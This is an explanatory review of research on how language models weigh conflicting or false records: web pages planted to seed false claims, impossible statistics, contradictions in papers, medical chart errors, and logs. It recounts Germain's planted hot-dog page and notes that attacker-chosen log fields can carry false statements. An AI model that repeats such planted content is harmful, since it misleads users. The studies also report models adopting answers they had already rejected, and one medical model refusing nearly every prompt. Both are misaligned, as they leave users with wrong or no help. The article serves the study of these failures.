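In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain described how he had planted a false claim in several AI products with a single web page. According to the Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, a partial reprint of his article, he wrote a post on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a 2026 South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not present it as fact.

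Almost everything about the source should have counted against it. Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site gets little traffic, and the page praised the site's owner. The chatbots sometimes mentioned that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a statement that it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously, even though the statement came from the same author and was no more reliable than the rest of the page.

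The case resembles the first task of the SMeL Test. Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, so a search could find no better page to compare with Germain's. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a similar case, in which researchers published fake papers about an invented disease called bixonimania and chatbots then presented it as real. There was no genuine literature to contradict those papers either.

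Attempts to plant a claim do not always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted material on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited a made-up concept within a week, but the researchers' attempts with most other topics failed.

Chatbots also did well when the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested them on state propaganda. The testers wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. Stories like these usually attract published rebuttals, which give a model a better source to prefer. That may explain much of the difference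 from the hot dog ranking, but it can't explain all of it, because the AI summaries above search results did worse on the same false stories.

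## How models judge a record by its content

When a record has no useful source label and nothing contradicts it, a reader can still check whether its claims make sense. Some checks compare two passages. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) describes an edit that makes a research paper's abstract claim a 2.5× speed-up while its results still report 2.25×. Other checks compare a number with the method behind it. In a survey of 40 people, each person counts for 2.5%, so 30% or 32.5% could have agreed, but not 31%. Checking dates and units takes only a little general knowledge. A lab can't have reported on a blood sample two days before a nurse took it, and a patient can't have a temperature of 98.6 °C, which is close to the boiling point of water, so the writer must have meant Fahrenheit.

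A failed check shows that something is wrong, but often not what. The temperature is easy to correct, but the reader can't tell from the two speed-ups which one is right. The reader also has to decide how much one mistake should lower trust in the rest of the record.

### Six versions of one claim

The message threads that Pradhan and Goley gave to six models test whether models make such checks when they have several sources to combine. In each thread, the model estimates a number, which is either the share of customers a software company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease in a county. The four sources are a senior colleague, an institution such as a bank, an analyst, and a third party such as a customer. The researchers wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

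- a bare estimate
- a sound method without statistics
- a sound method with valid statistics
- a sound method with impossible statistics
- an unsuitable method, described in technical jargon, without statistics
- the same unsuitable method with statistics

They also varied which sources agreed, which ones disclosed a conflict of interest, and whether the senior colleague's rank was mentioned. This gave 2,304 combinations for each of the three topics, and over a million trials in all. They measured a model's reliance on the analyst with the Source Preference Index:

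SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other sources. Suppose the analyst puts customer retention at 75% and the other sources put it at 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. A model that answers 60% has an SPI of 14/29, or about 0.48, so its estimate is roughly halfway between that average and the analyst's figure.

In the valid version of the retention message, the analyst studied 2,400 accounts and reports 75% with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%. In the impossible version, the interval is 74.97–75.03%, which is 0.06 percentage points wide. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n accounts is

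√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times narrower than that, and would require about 8 million accounts. A simpler check gives the same verdict. One account is 0.04% of 2,400, so a single extra cancellation would push the estimate outside the interval.

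The other two statistics are harder to fault. The advertising analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. If seven regions received the adverts, there were 3,432 ways to choose them, and a test that compares the actual choice with all the alternatives can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst never mentions that test, so the reader has to work out that it applies. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97, where the valid version has 0.71. Pradhan and Goley argue that measurement error limits this correlation to about 0.75, but they also cite published values of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is very suspicious but not strictly impossible.

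### The same flaw alone and in a thread

Pradhan and Goley first showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to review the claim for statistical issues. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. The first row of the table gives the range across models. The other rows give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate in the thread, averaged over the six models. If the four sources were weighted equally, the analyst's share would be 25%.

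| | Customer retention | Advertising return | Disease prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews naming the flaw when the model saw the claim alone | 95–100% | 0–23% | 20–97% |
| Influence with a sound method and no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Influence with valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Influence with impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

In threads where the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to a sound method increased the models' reliance on the analyst. Adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. Unsuitable methods had little effect, so the models responded to the kind of analysis described but not to whether its numbers were possible.

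The 74% combines topics with very different results. For customer retention, where the flaw is most obvious, impossible statistics added only about 30% as much influence as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst practically the same weight as when the message had no statistics. These models clearly didn't take the impossible interval at face value, though a careful reader might trust an analyst who reports one less than an analyst who reports no interval.

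In the advertising threads, the models treated the impossible p-value as valid. This was probably a lack of knowledge, since they had rarely identified that flaw on its own either. The disease prevalence case is the best evidence that models can detect a flaw without acting on it. Five of the six models named the flaw in at least 75% of reviews, yet all six gave the analyst more weight with a correlation of 0.97, which looks better if unchecked, than with 0.71.

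To test whether the precise number makes the analyst seem more credible or only pulls the estimate towards it, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% for the analyst with a bare estimate. Retention was again the exception for some models, with Opus choosing the analyst 98% of the time when the interval was valid and 52% when it was impossible.

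### Noticing a flaw and relying on it anyway

A model might fail to discount a bad statistic because it never checks it, or because it checks and then ignores the result. Five of the models produced reasoning that Pradhan and Goley could read, and one of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified all of it. In the retention threads, the models questioned the impossible interval in between 12% and 29% of these reasoning traces. On the other two topics, no model questioned the statistic in more than about 6% of traces.

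Models often endorsed the analyst even after questioning the statistic. When they questioned the retention interval, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time, Sonnet 48%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 77%. On the other topics, the rates for all three were between 84% and 96%. In one trace, Qwen3 32B wrote that the interval "seems almost too precise", but assumed it was correct and adopted the analyst's estimate of 75% in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the fan fiction in the SMeL Test in much the same way.

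The two rates combined mean that Sonnet questioned the interval and withheld its endorsement in about 15% of retention traces. Most of the shortfall therefore came from traces with no sign of doubt, and a smaller part from doubts that the model overrode. The exact split is uncertain because the automatic classifier missed some of the questioning. When one of the researchers classified 100 traces by hand, he found questioning in 24, including 11 that the classifier had missed.

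Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a starker version of the gap in twelve open-weight models. In separate trials, they asked a model to solve a problem, to judge a proposed answer to it, and to solve it with the same proposed answer supplied by a user or a software tool. Some problems required a set of true-or-false values that satisfied a list of conditions. Checking such an answer against the list is much easier than finding one. Yet models adopted between 93% and 100% of the supplied answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. On some problems in physics and molecular biology, the rate reached 99.4%.

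Adopting a wrong answer may barely lower a model's accuracy on problems it couldn't have solved anyway. Reporting that the supplied answer fails would still be better, since the user or the tool's designer could then do something about it.

Newer models show a similar gap in how they use a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. They then swapped the two histories and measured how far each model's choices shifted toward the source that now had the better history. The shift was 100 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8 27B. When asked directly, all four identified the better source at least 98% of the time.

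Zhang and colleagues also varied whether a photograph, log or other document showed the disputed item's full identifier or only part of it. A partial identifier is weaker evidence, but this difference changed no model's choices by more than about 15 points. It changed the choices of GPT-6 Sol, the model that made the fullest use of a source's history, by only 5 points.

### Credibility inside the model

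Researchers can also look for these judgements in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from those numbers. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on one topic and tested them on another, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising one topic's vocabulary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes for whether the analyst's method was sound or unsuitable scored 0.83 in Qwen3 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1 32B. Probes for whether the statistics were valid or impossible scored 0.52 and 0.56, barely above chance.

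When a model saw the claim alone, the second kind of probe appeared to score 0.87 or 0.88. Pradhan and Goley infer that the models represent the validity of numbers in isolation and lose that information in the thread. The inference is shaky because their averages give a probe that is consistently wrong as much credit as one that is consistently right. For example, a probe trained on the disease claims ranked the retention claims in exactly the wrong order. A probe that had found a general representation of validity should not have reversed on a new topic. The probes may instead have picked up superficial features, such as the long rows of zeros in the impossible p-values.

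Because a probe shows only that information is present, Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing to test whether the model uses it. They scrambled the model's input for the analyst's method and statistics, which changed the estimate. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the estimate recovered. The pattern of recovery was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics, which suggests that the model processed them alike. The analyst's presentation had a strong effect when nobody agreed with her and almost none when most of the others did.

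Most of the tracing used Qwen3 32B, with a partial repeat on OLMo. The tracing left out the written reasoning that normally precedes an answer. Qwen relied least on the analyst, with an SPI of 0.24, while the other models ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7. Qwen may be a poor guide to Claude Opus 4.5, which did discount the impossible interval. The thread always had the same four sources, so neither the tracing nor the behavioural results show what happens with two documents or fifty.

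The weakness seems to persist through training. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo at several stages, from early fine-tuning to the end of reinforcement learning. The difference in SPI between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. They suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model learns little from its training text about what to do when they aren't.

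Kawada and Kellis tested more directly whether a model uses its own verdict. In a Llama model, they could read from the activations whether the model judged a proposed answer valid, but changing that part of the activations barely affected the final answer. In a Gemma model, the same kind of change did alter the answer. A model can therefore represent a verdict clearly and still make little use of it, though this differs between models.

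A model's judgment of a record's content can also affect its answer and still be outweighed by a stronger signal. Liao and Cao (2026) studied this in *Brand-as-Memory*, using small vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models screenshots of news articles and changed either the newspaper's name alone or the article itself, replacing named sources and public records with anonymous sources and sensational wording. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the name affected the model's credibility rating about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. Both effects arose in the same middle-to-late layers and passed through them equally well, so the name outweighed the evidence without blocking it. When asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model answered from the text, and the name had almost no effect.

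Liao and Cao consider this too much deference to the outlet. But they measured credibility by asking whether "this" was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The newspaper's name is highly relevant to that question, and one badly sourced article shouldn't make a reader stop trusting Reuters. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a fairer test.

### Telling the model to check

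If models can find flaws when asked, one remedy is to ask them in the thread. Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions. The first told the model to think critically about all the sources. The second told it to check each source's statistics for internal consistency and flag any inconsistencies. The third, which they call an oracle checklist, listed the kinds of flaw used in the experiment. It told the model to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether a correlation exceeded known limits and whether the method suited the study, and to give less weight to any source that failed.

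The general prompt had no meaningful effect. When the other two prompts lowered a model's reliance on impossible statistics, they usually lowered its reliance on valid ones too. This is why Pradhan and Goley saw only blanket scepticism. Their criterion is strict because it allows no loss of trust in valid statistics. Another way to measure discernment is to subtract a model's SPI with impossible statistics from its SPI with valid ones.

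| Difference in SPI, valid minus impossible | No added prompt | Verify the statistics | Oracle checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

By this measure, the checklist improved discernment in all six models. It also made Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 rely less on records in general, and Qwen and OLMo rely more, even on the impossible statistics. The gains in discernment were modest, even though only someone who already knew the flaws could have written the checklist. They would probably be larger without the advertising threads, where the models could rarely detect the problem.

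In the original comparison, when the models saw a claim alone, they had fewer sources to deal with, but they were also told to look for statistical issues. Adding a similar instruction to the thread took Opus from almost no discernment to a difference of 0.20. So for Opus at least, part of the apparent effect of the crowded thread came from the lack of that instruction.

Other experiments found larger effects from prompts that spelled out how to use the evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping the sources' histories changed one Qwen model's choices by 1 point. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised this to about 26 points, and adding a general rule for weighting evidence raised it to 64. A second model of the same size improved similarly, but a smaller one didn't. Liao and Cao reduced the influence of the newspaper's name by 89% with a one-sentence instruction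 to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet. In both experiments the model only had to use a fact already stated in the text, whereas Pradhan and Goley's models had to find the flaw first and also deal with three other sources.

### Contradictions in long documents

In a long document, the passage that exposes an error may be many pages away from it. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, after checking that a reviewer could in principle detect each one. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed the papers. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check each paper's claims.

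Both models did best on invalid statistical claims, such as saying that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". Such a claim contradicts itself within one sentence, because 0.08 is above the usual threshold for significance. Pixtral caught about two-thirds of these claims in ordinary reviews. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls with depth when the paper's tables show it rising.

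These are older models, and better ones find much more. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 AI papers. They mapped how each paper's statements supported one another and measured how many steps separated each altered statement from a main claim. Their own system, which had Claude Sonnet 4 read the paper in three passes, found over 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. A contradiction counted as found if any one of four reviews identified it. Detection fell as the altered statements got further from the main claims. Focusing on main claims makes sense for a peer reviewer, but a wrong dose in a medical chart can matter a great deal even when it isn't the main point of the note.

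The older systems in that comparison used GPT models. When Teo and colleagues switched one of them to Claude Sonnet 4, it improved considerably but remained well behind the three-pass system. Both the model and the method of reading therefore mattered.

All these figures come from inserted errors, which may be easier to find than real ones. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of Teo and colleagues' contradictions didn't flow naturally from the surrounding text. The three-pass system identified the stated problem in 16% of papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, or 26% if a similar criticism counted. Part of the drop may be due to the subject, since most of these papers were in mathematics and physics. A faulty proof also differs from a contradiction because it can be wrong without conflicting with another passage.

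Finding more errors is less useful if the model also raises more false alarms, and Alharbi doesn't report whether the instruction to cross-check had that effect. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measures both rates for legal citations, some of which the researchers had corrupted. More reasoning raised the share of harder errors that GPT-5.4 caught from 48.5% to 59.8% in court opinions and from 64% to 82% in legal briefs. But models and prompts that caught more errors generally flagged more valid citations too. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-alarm rates, 4.1% for opinions and 5.4% for briefs, but caught fewer of the harder errors than two cheaper Claude models.

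Newer models were not reliably better in that test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the best result on the harder errors, at 82.7%. This tie and the gain from changing the model in Teo and colleagues' test suggest that contradiction detection has improved since the weakest models, but not steadily with each release. Much stronger models are now available, and their performance on such tests can't be inferred from these older results.

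When the conflicting passage is in another document, the model has to find that document first. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that searches Wikipedia for passages related to a claim, looks for conflicts and passes them to a person for review. The researchers estimate that about 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with something else on the site. When conflicts are this rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds. For example, if a checker caught 90% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 5% of other facts, then among 1,000 facts it would flag about 30 of the 33 real conflicts and 48 facts that conflict with nothing.

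## Errors in medical charts and system logs

Some false records pass every check on their source and content. Hospital charts contain many of them, because a wrong entry can come from a competent author, describe ordinary medicine and contradict none of the entries around it.

Some errors in medical charts come from copying. A doctor who starts today's note from yesterday's may leave "day 3 of antibiotics" in place on day 5. The phrase was true when first written, so the mistake can be caught only by checking the date of the first dose. Medication lists also go out of date. A patient stops taking a drug, nobody deletes it, and the list still shows a real drug at a sensible dose. Wrong-patient errors can happen when a clinician has two charts open and types into the wrong one. The entry may be accurate but describe somebody else. Software that drafts notes also adds errors, for example by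 recording a passing remark as a diagnosis under consideration.

A single error rate for charts would hide large differences between kinds of entry. A test can settle whether a recorded penicillin allergy is real, and it usually shows that the entry was wrong. Few other entries have such a test, so researchers usually have to ask doctors to read the notes, and doctors often disagree. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) cites an exercise in which two doctors checked the same 242 notes, some of them with an injected error. The doctors agreed on whether a note contained an error only 69% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%, so an error rate based on chart review is quite uncertain.

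### Fabricated details and one-line warnings

Injected errors avoid this problem, because the experimenters know what they changed. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave six models 300 doctor-designed cases that included fabricated diseases, lab values and clinical signs. Medical Economics (2025) reports that without any safeguard, the models accepted the fabrications in as many as 83% of cases. They often wrote about the invented diseases as if they were real, even though a model has some reason to doubt that a disease exists if it has never come across it.

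Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the researchers then began the prompt with a one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, this cut the errors nearly in half. The figures count only fabrications, so they don't show whether the warning also made the models doubt genuine details. The warning applied to the whole record, without indicating which details might be false.

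Members of the same group then tested whether models find a false claim when someone asks them to look for one. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, used three collections of text:

- real discharge notes, which sum up a hospital stay, each with one false recommendation that two doctors had inserted
- 140 health myths from online forums
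- 300 short invented cases that doctors wrote and checked

The discharge notes came from MIMIC, a database of anonymised hospital records. The basic prompt asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, so a model that accepted a false claim did so despite being asked to look for one. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* includes a summary from The Lancet that says the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The researchers' own announcement, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives lower figures of nine models and over a million prompts.

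With the basic prompt, the models accepted nearly a third of the false claims. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports acceptance rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum myths. One of the altered notes advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is weak evidence for this, because the collections contained different claims. The myths included one about rectal garlic, which is harder to believe than the claim about cold milk, whoever makes it. Popular myths also often have published rebuttals that a model could have learned from. The models accepted few of the false claims in the invented cases, although doctors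 had written those too. They may have accepted more in the discharge notes because each note surrounds one false line with many true ones, while a short case has fewer.

A cleaner comparison in the same study changed only the framing of the claim. Acceptance rose when the prompt added that a senior clinician with extensive experience confirmed the claim, or that ignoring it could have serious consequences. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when the prompt added that many people supported the claim, perhaps because the models recognised a textbook fallacy. An endorsement from an unnamed clinician is just as easy to type, but it raised acceptance for the discharge notes and the invented cases, though it made no material difference for the forum myths.

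Larger models generally accepted fewer of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accepted 10.6%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer nearly every prompt. All the material contained something false, so such a model would look ideal if judged by its acceptance rate alone.

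Mount Sinai researchers tested reminders again in 2026, this time against unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes 601 cases in which 20 open-weight models chose between potentially harmful and safe actions. Of these, 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from MIMIC. Reminding the models to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety lowered the rate of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

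Refusing an unsafe order is a different skill from spotting a false entry, though a clinician's order in a chart can call for both. The harmful-choice rate also has the same weakness as the acceptance rate, since a model that escalated every request would score perfectly. In about a fifth of the study's groups of ten identical runs, the model's answers fell into more than one category, and some groups contained both safe and harmful choices. Tests that run each case only once can therefore miss a failure that would later occur in a hospital.

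### When models write the notes that models read

When software uses a model to write medical charts, a later model may read what the earlier one wrote. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when the earlier model records a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. In their example, a doctor writes "local recurrence unlikely" in a cancer patient's chart because the patient keeps asking about recurrence. A model could mistake this for a sign that the doctors are actively considering one.

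The researchers took the notes from 300 hospital admissions in an older version of MIMIC, which predates AI-written notes. For each admission, they chose a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record. Some of these often accompany the patient's main illness (related), and others rarely do (unrelated). A model made a control version of the notes by rephrasing one passage without changing its meaning. It then made a test version by adding the diagnosis to that passage as an unconfirmed possibility. A second model, the reader, summarized the hospital stay from each version.

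The share of added diagnoses that reached the summary is

π = average of m(with the diagnosis) × [1 − m(control)]

where m is 1 if the summary mentions the diagnosis as possible or confirmed, and 0 if it doesn't. An admission therefore counts only if the diagnosis appears in the summary of the altered notes and is absent from the summary of the control. The table gives this share for six readers, along with another model's rating of the accuracy of their summaries of the original notes.

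| Reader | Related diagnoses | Unrelated diagnoses | Rated accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two readers with the most accurate summaries passed on the most unsupported diagnoses. This makes sense because the instructions told readers to write only from the notes and to keep any "possible" as a "possible". The readers almost always did so, and stated an added diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of pairs. A thorough summariser following these instructions should include the added diagnosis unless it also checks whether anything else in the chart supports it, which it was not asked to do. The rates therefore measure how often a faithful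 summariser repeats an error, and are a poor measure of whether the model could have caught it.

Longer additions seemed more likely to reach the main reader's summary. Of the shortest additions, those with one to six words, 6.6% reached it, compared with about 14% of those with seven to twelve words. These groups were small.

Ordinary quality scores did not reliably distinguish summaries of the altered notes from summaries of the control notes. Liu and colleagues compared the two sets on five measures, including similarity to the doctor's own summary and ratings by another model. Only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, which is no more than chance would produce. One extra phrase in a long summary hardly changes a score for the whole document, even if it could lead to a patient being sent for a scan.

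A clinician on the research team then examined 24 pairs of summaries from the main reader and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be errors. Most of the other ten were reasonable given the record. The software had searched the chart for each diagnosis by its official name and listed synonyms, so it could miss one that a doctor had written another way. The headline rates of 24.6% and 16.1% therefore include some diagnoses that a doctor might have found useful. Seven of the 14 errors reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers had chosen the pairs so that the diagnosis had spread in half of them, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often errors spread.

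Liu and colleagues also tested AI-written notes with no deliberate errors. They inserted either AI summaries of earlier notes or the same length of copied human text into the record. When the insertions made up a quarter of the record, all seven readers in this test wrote summaries slightly less similar to the doctor's with AI-written text than with human text. The difference was 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points on one measure of word overlap. With AI-written text, the main reader's summaries were also longer and contained more claims that were missing from the doctor's summary, but hardly more that contradicted it.

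When a model rewrote the copied notes in its own words while keeping their content, the effect disappeared, so the cause must be what the AI summaries include, not how they are worded. The copied text did almost no damage in this test, but it came from ordinary notes. Copying a false entry may be more harmful, since in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, repeating a claim made models more likely to treat it as true.

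### Asking a model to find the error

MEDEC is a public benchmark for finding errors in clinical notes. Clinically trained annotators inserted one error into 54% of its 3,848 texts and left the rest correct, so the benchmark can also measure false alarms. In one altered text, an examination finds a double apical impulse, meaning each heartbeat can be felt twice on the chest. The text diagnoses a narrowed aortic valve, but the finding points to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

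Ahmed and colleagues tested nine models on the 925 texts in MEDEC's test set. They gave each model either ten random examples from the training set or the ten most similar to the note being checked, and also tried GPT-4.1 with instructions but no examples. The examples included notes without errors as well as corrected errors. The rates below come from their reported accuracy, false alarms and results for each type of error.

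| Model and prompt | Faulty notes flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 64% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, ten random examples | 67% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1, ten similar examples | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-5, ten random examples | 96% | 55% |
| GPT-5, ten similar examples | 95% | 48% |

With similar examples, both models improved modestly, flagging fewer sound notes while catching nearly as many errors. Most of the prompts in Pradhan and Goley's experiment did not make the models more selective in this way. Examples of sound notes may help because they show the model what a normal note looks like, which an instruction to be careful does not do.

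With similar examples, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had nearly the same overall accuracy (73% and 74%), but they made very different mistakes. GPT-5 missed few errors and flagged almost half of the sound notes. On the measure of sensitivity that Basta and colleagues used, z(H) − z(F), GPT-5 scored about 1.7 and GPT-4.1 about 1.2. GPT-5 was therefore better at telling faulty notes from sound ones, but its threshold for flagging a note was much too low. If only one note in 20 contained an error, about 9% of GPT-5's flags and 14% of GPT-4.1's would be right.

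On the full test, GPT-4.1 picked out the erroneous sentence in about 62% of the faulty notes. When the researchers ran it only on notes known to contain an error, it found the sentence in 79%. It could therefore locate some errors that it hadn't flagged, and part of its difficulty was in deciding whether a note contained an error.

The two doctors in the original MEDEC study reached 80% and 72% accuracy on the notes they read. The best models of 2025 scored in roughly the same range, and current models may do better. But most of MEDEC's texts come from medical exam questions, which are written so that the findings point to one answer. An inserted error conflicts with those findings, so a reader with enough medical knowledge can catch it. There is no such conflict when a record still lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last month. MEDEC's five types of error (diagnosis, management,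 treatment, medication and the organism behind an infection) mostly test medical knowledge, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can spot an outdated medication list or an entry from another patient's chart.

Catching an error helps only if someone acts on the warning. In a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a language model raised a red alert when it judged that a clinician's documentation was incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified. Correct antibiotic use did not clearly differ between clinicians with and without the system, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a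 sizeable effect in either direction. The panel reviewed only alerts, so its ratings don't measure how many errors the model missed.

### How logs and tools go wrong

A log is a list of events that software records automatically, usually with a time on each line. Logs contain no human charting mistakes, which can make them look more trustworthy than they are. The same is true of output from the tools a model uses, such as a database query or a calculator.

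Some tool faults produce an error message, but a silent fault produces output that looks normal. A query for a patient's potassium results might return the oldest 20 of 35 with no sign that any are missing, or a broken sensor might repeat its last reading for hours. The best checks compare the output with something outside it. A model can run the query a second way, test the tool on a question with a known answer, or check whether a temperature has stayed the same to a tenth of a degree all night. Detecting a wrong output may not be enough, since Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopt answers they have already rejected.

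Missing entries are harder to notice than false ones, because there is no statement to examine. The more reliably a log records an event, the more strongly the lack of an entry suggests that the event didn't happen. Suppose a server had an even chance of restarting overnight, and the log shows no restart. If the logging system loses 2% of entries, the probability of a restart falls to about 2%. If it loses 40%, the probability falls only to 29%. Heavy losses are most likely during a failure, since a full disk or a crash can also stop the logging. A model that treats "no entry" as "no event" will therefore make most of its mistakes during the periods that people want to investigate.

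Models seem to be poor at noticing omissions in general. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites work by Fox and colleagues in which models checking AI-written clinical notes could detect added or altered content but were near chance at detecting omissions.

Clock errors can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a web server logs a failure at 10:00:01 and a database logs one at 10:00:03. The web server appears to have failed first, but if the database's clock is five seconds fast, its failure really came at 9:59:58 and may have caused the other. A message that both machines logged can reveal the difference. If the web server sends a request at t₁ and gets the reply at t₄ on its own clock, and the database receives the request at t₂ and replies at t₃ on its clock, then the database's clock is ahead by

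[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

assuming that the message takes equally long in each direction. With times of 0.0, 5.1, 5.3 and 0.4 seconds past 10:00, this gives (5.1 + 4.9) / 2 = 5 seconds. Charts have a similar problem when a nurse enters several readings at the end of a shift and the software stamps them all with the time of typing.

Some log lines also contain text that an outsider chose. A web server typically records the time and result of each request itself, but it copies the requested address and browser name from whatever the visitor sent. An attacker can use those fields to place a false statement in an otherwise genuine log. A reader should therefore judge each field by its source, because the log is good evidence of when a request arrived but no evidence that the text inside it is true.

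### Checking an agent's log

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, leaves a log of its actions and their results. Developers increasingly use a second model, called a judge, to read that log and decide whether the agent worked correctly. Ghafouri tested six open-weight judges on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which agents look up results and place orders. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of a known type, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. A judge's score was the rate at which it flagged the faulty copies minus the rate at which it flagged their originals.

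The judges' performance depended most on what they could see. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and their score on these hidden errors was about zero. They still flagged 56% of the correct runs, which is close to guessing. Adding the agent's tool calls raised this score to between 0.46 and 0.49. Adding the record system's responses as well raised it to about 0.81, and the share of correct runs flagged fell to 7%.

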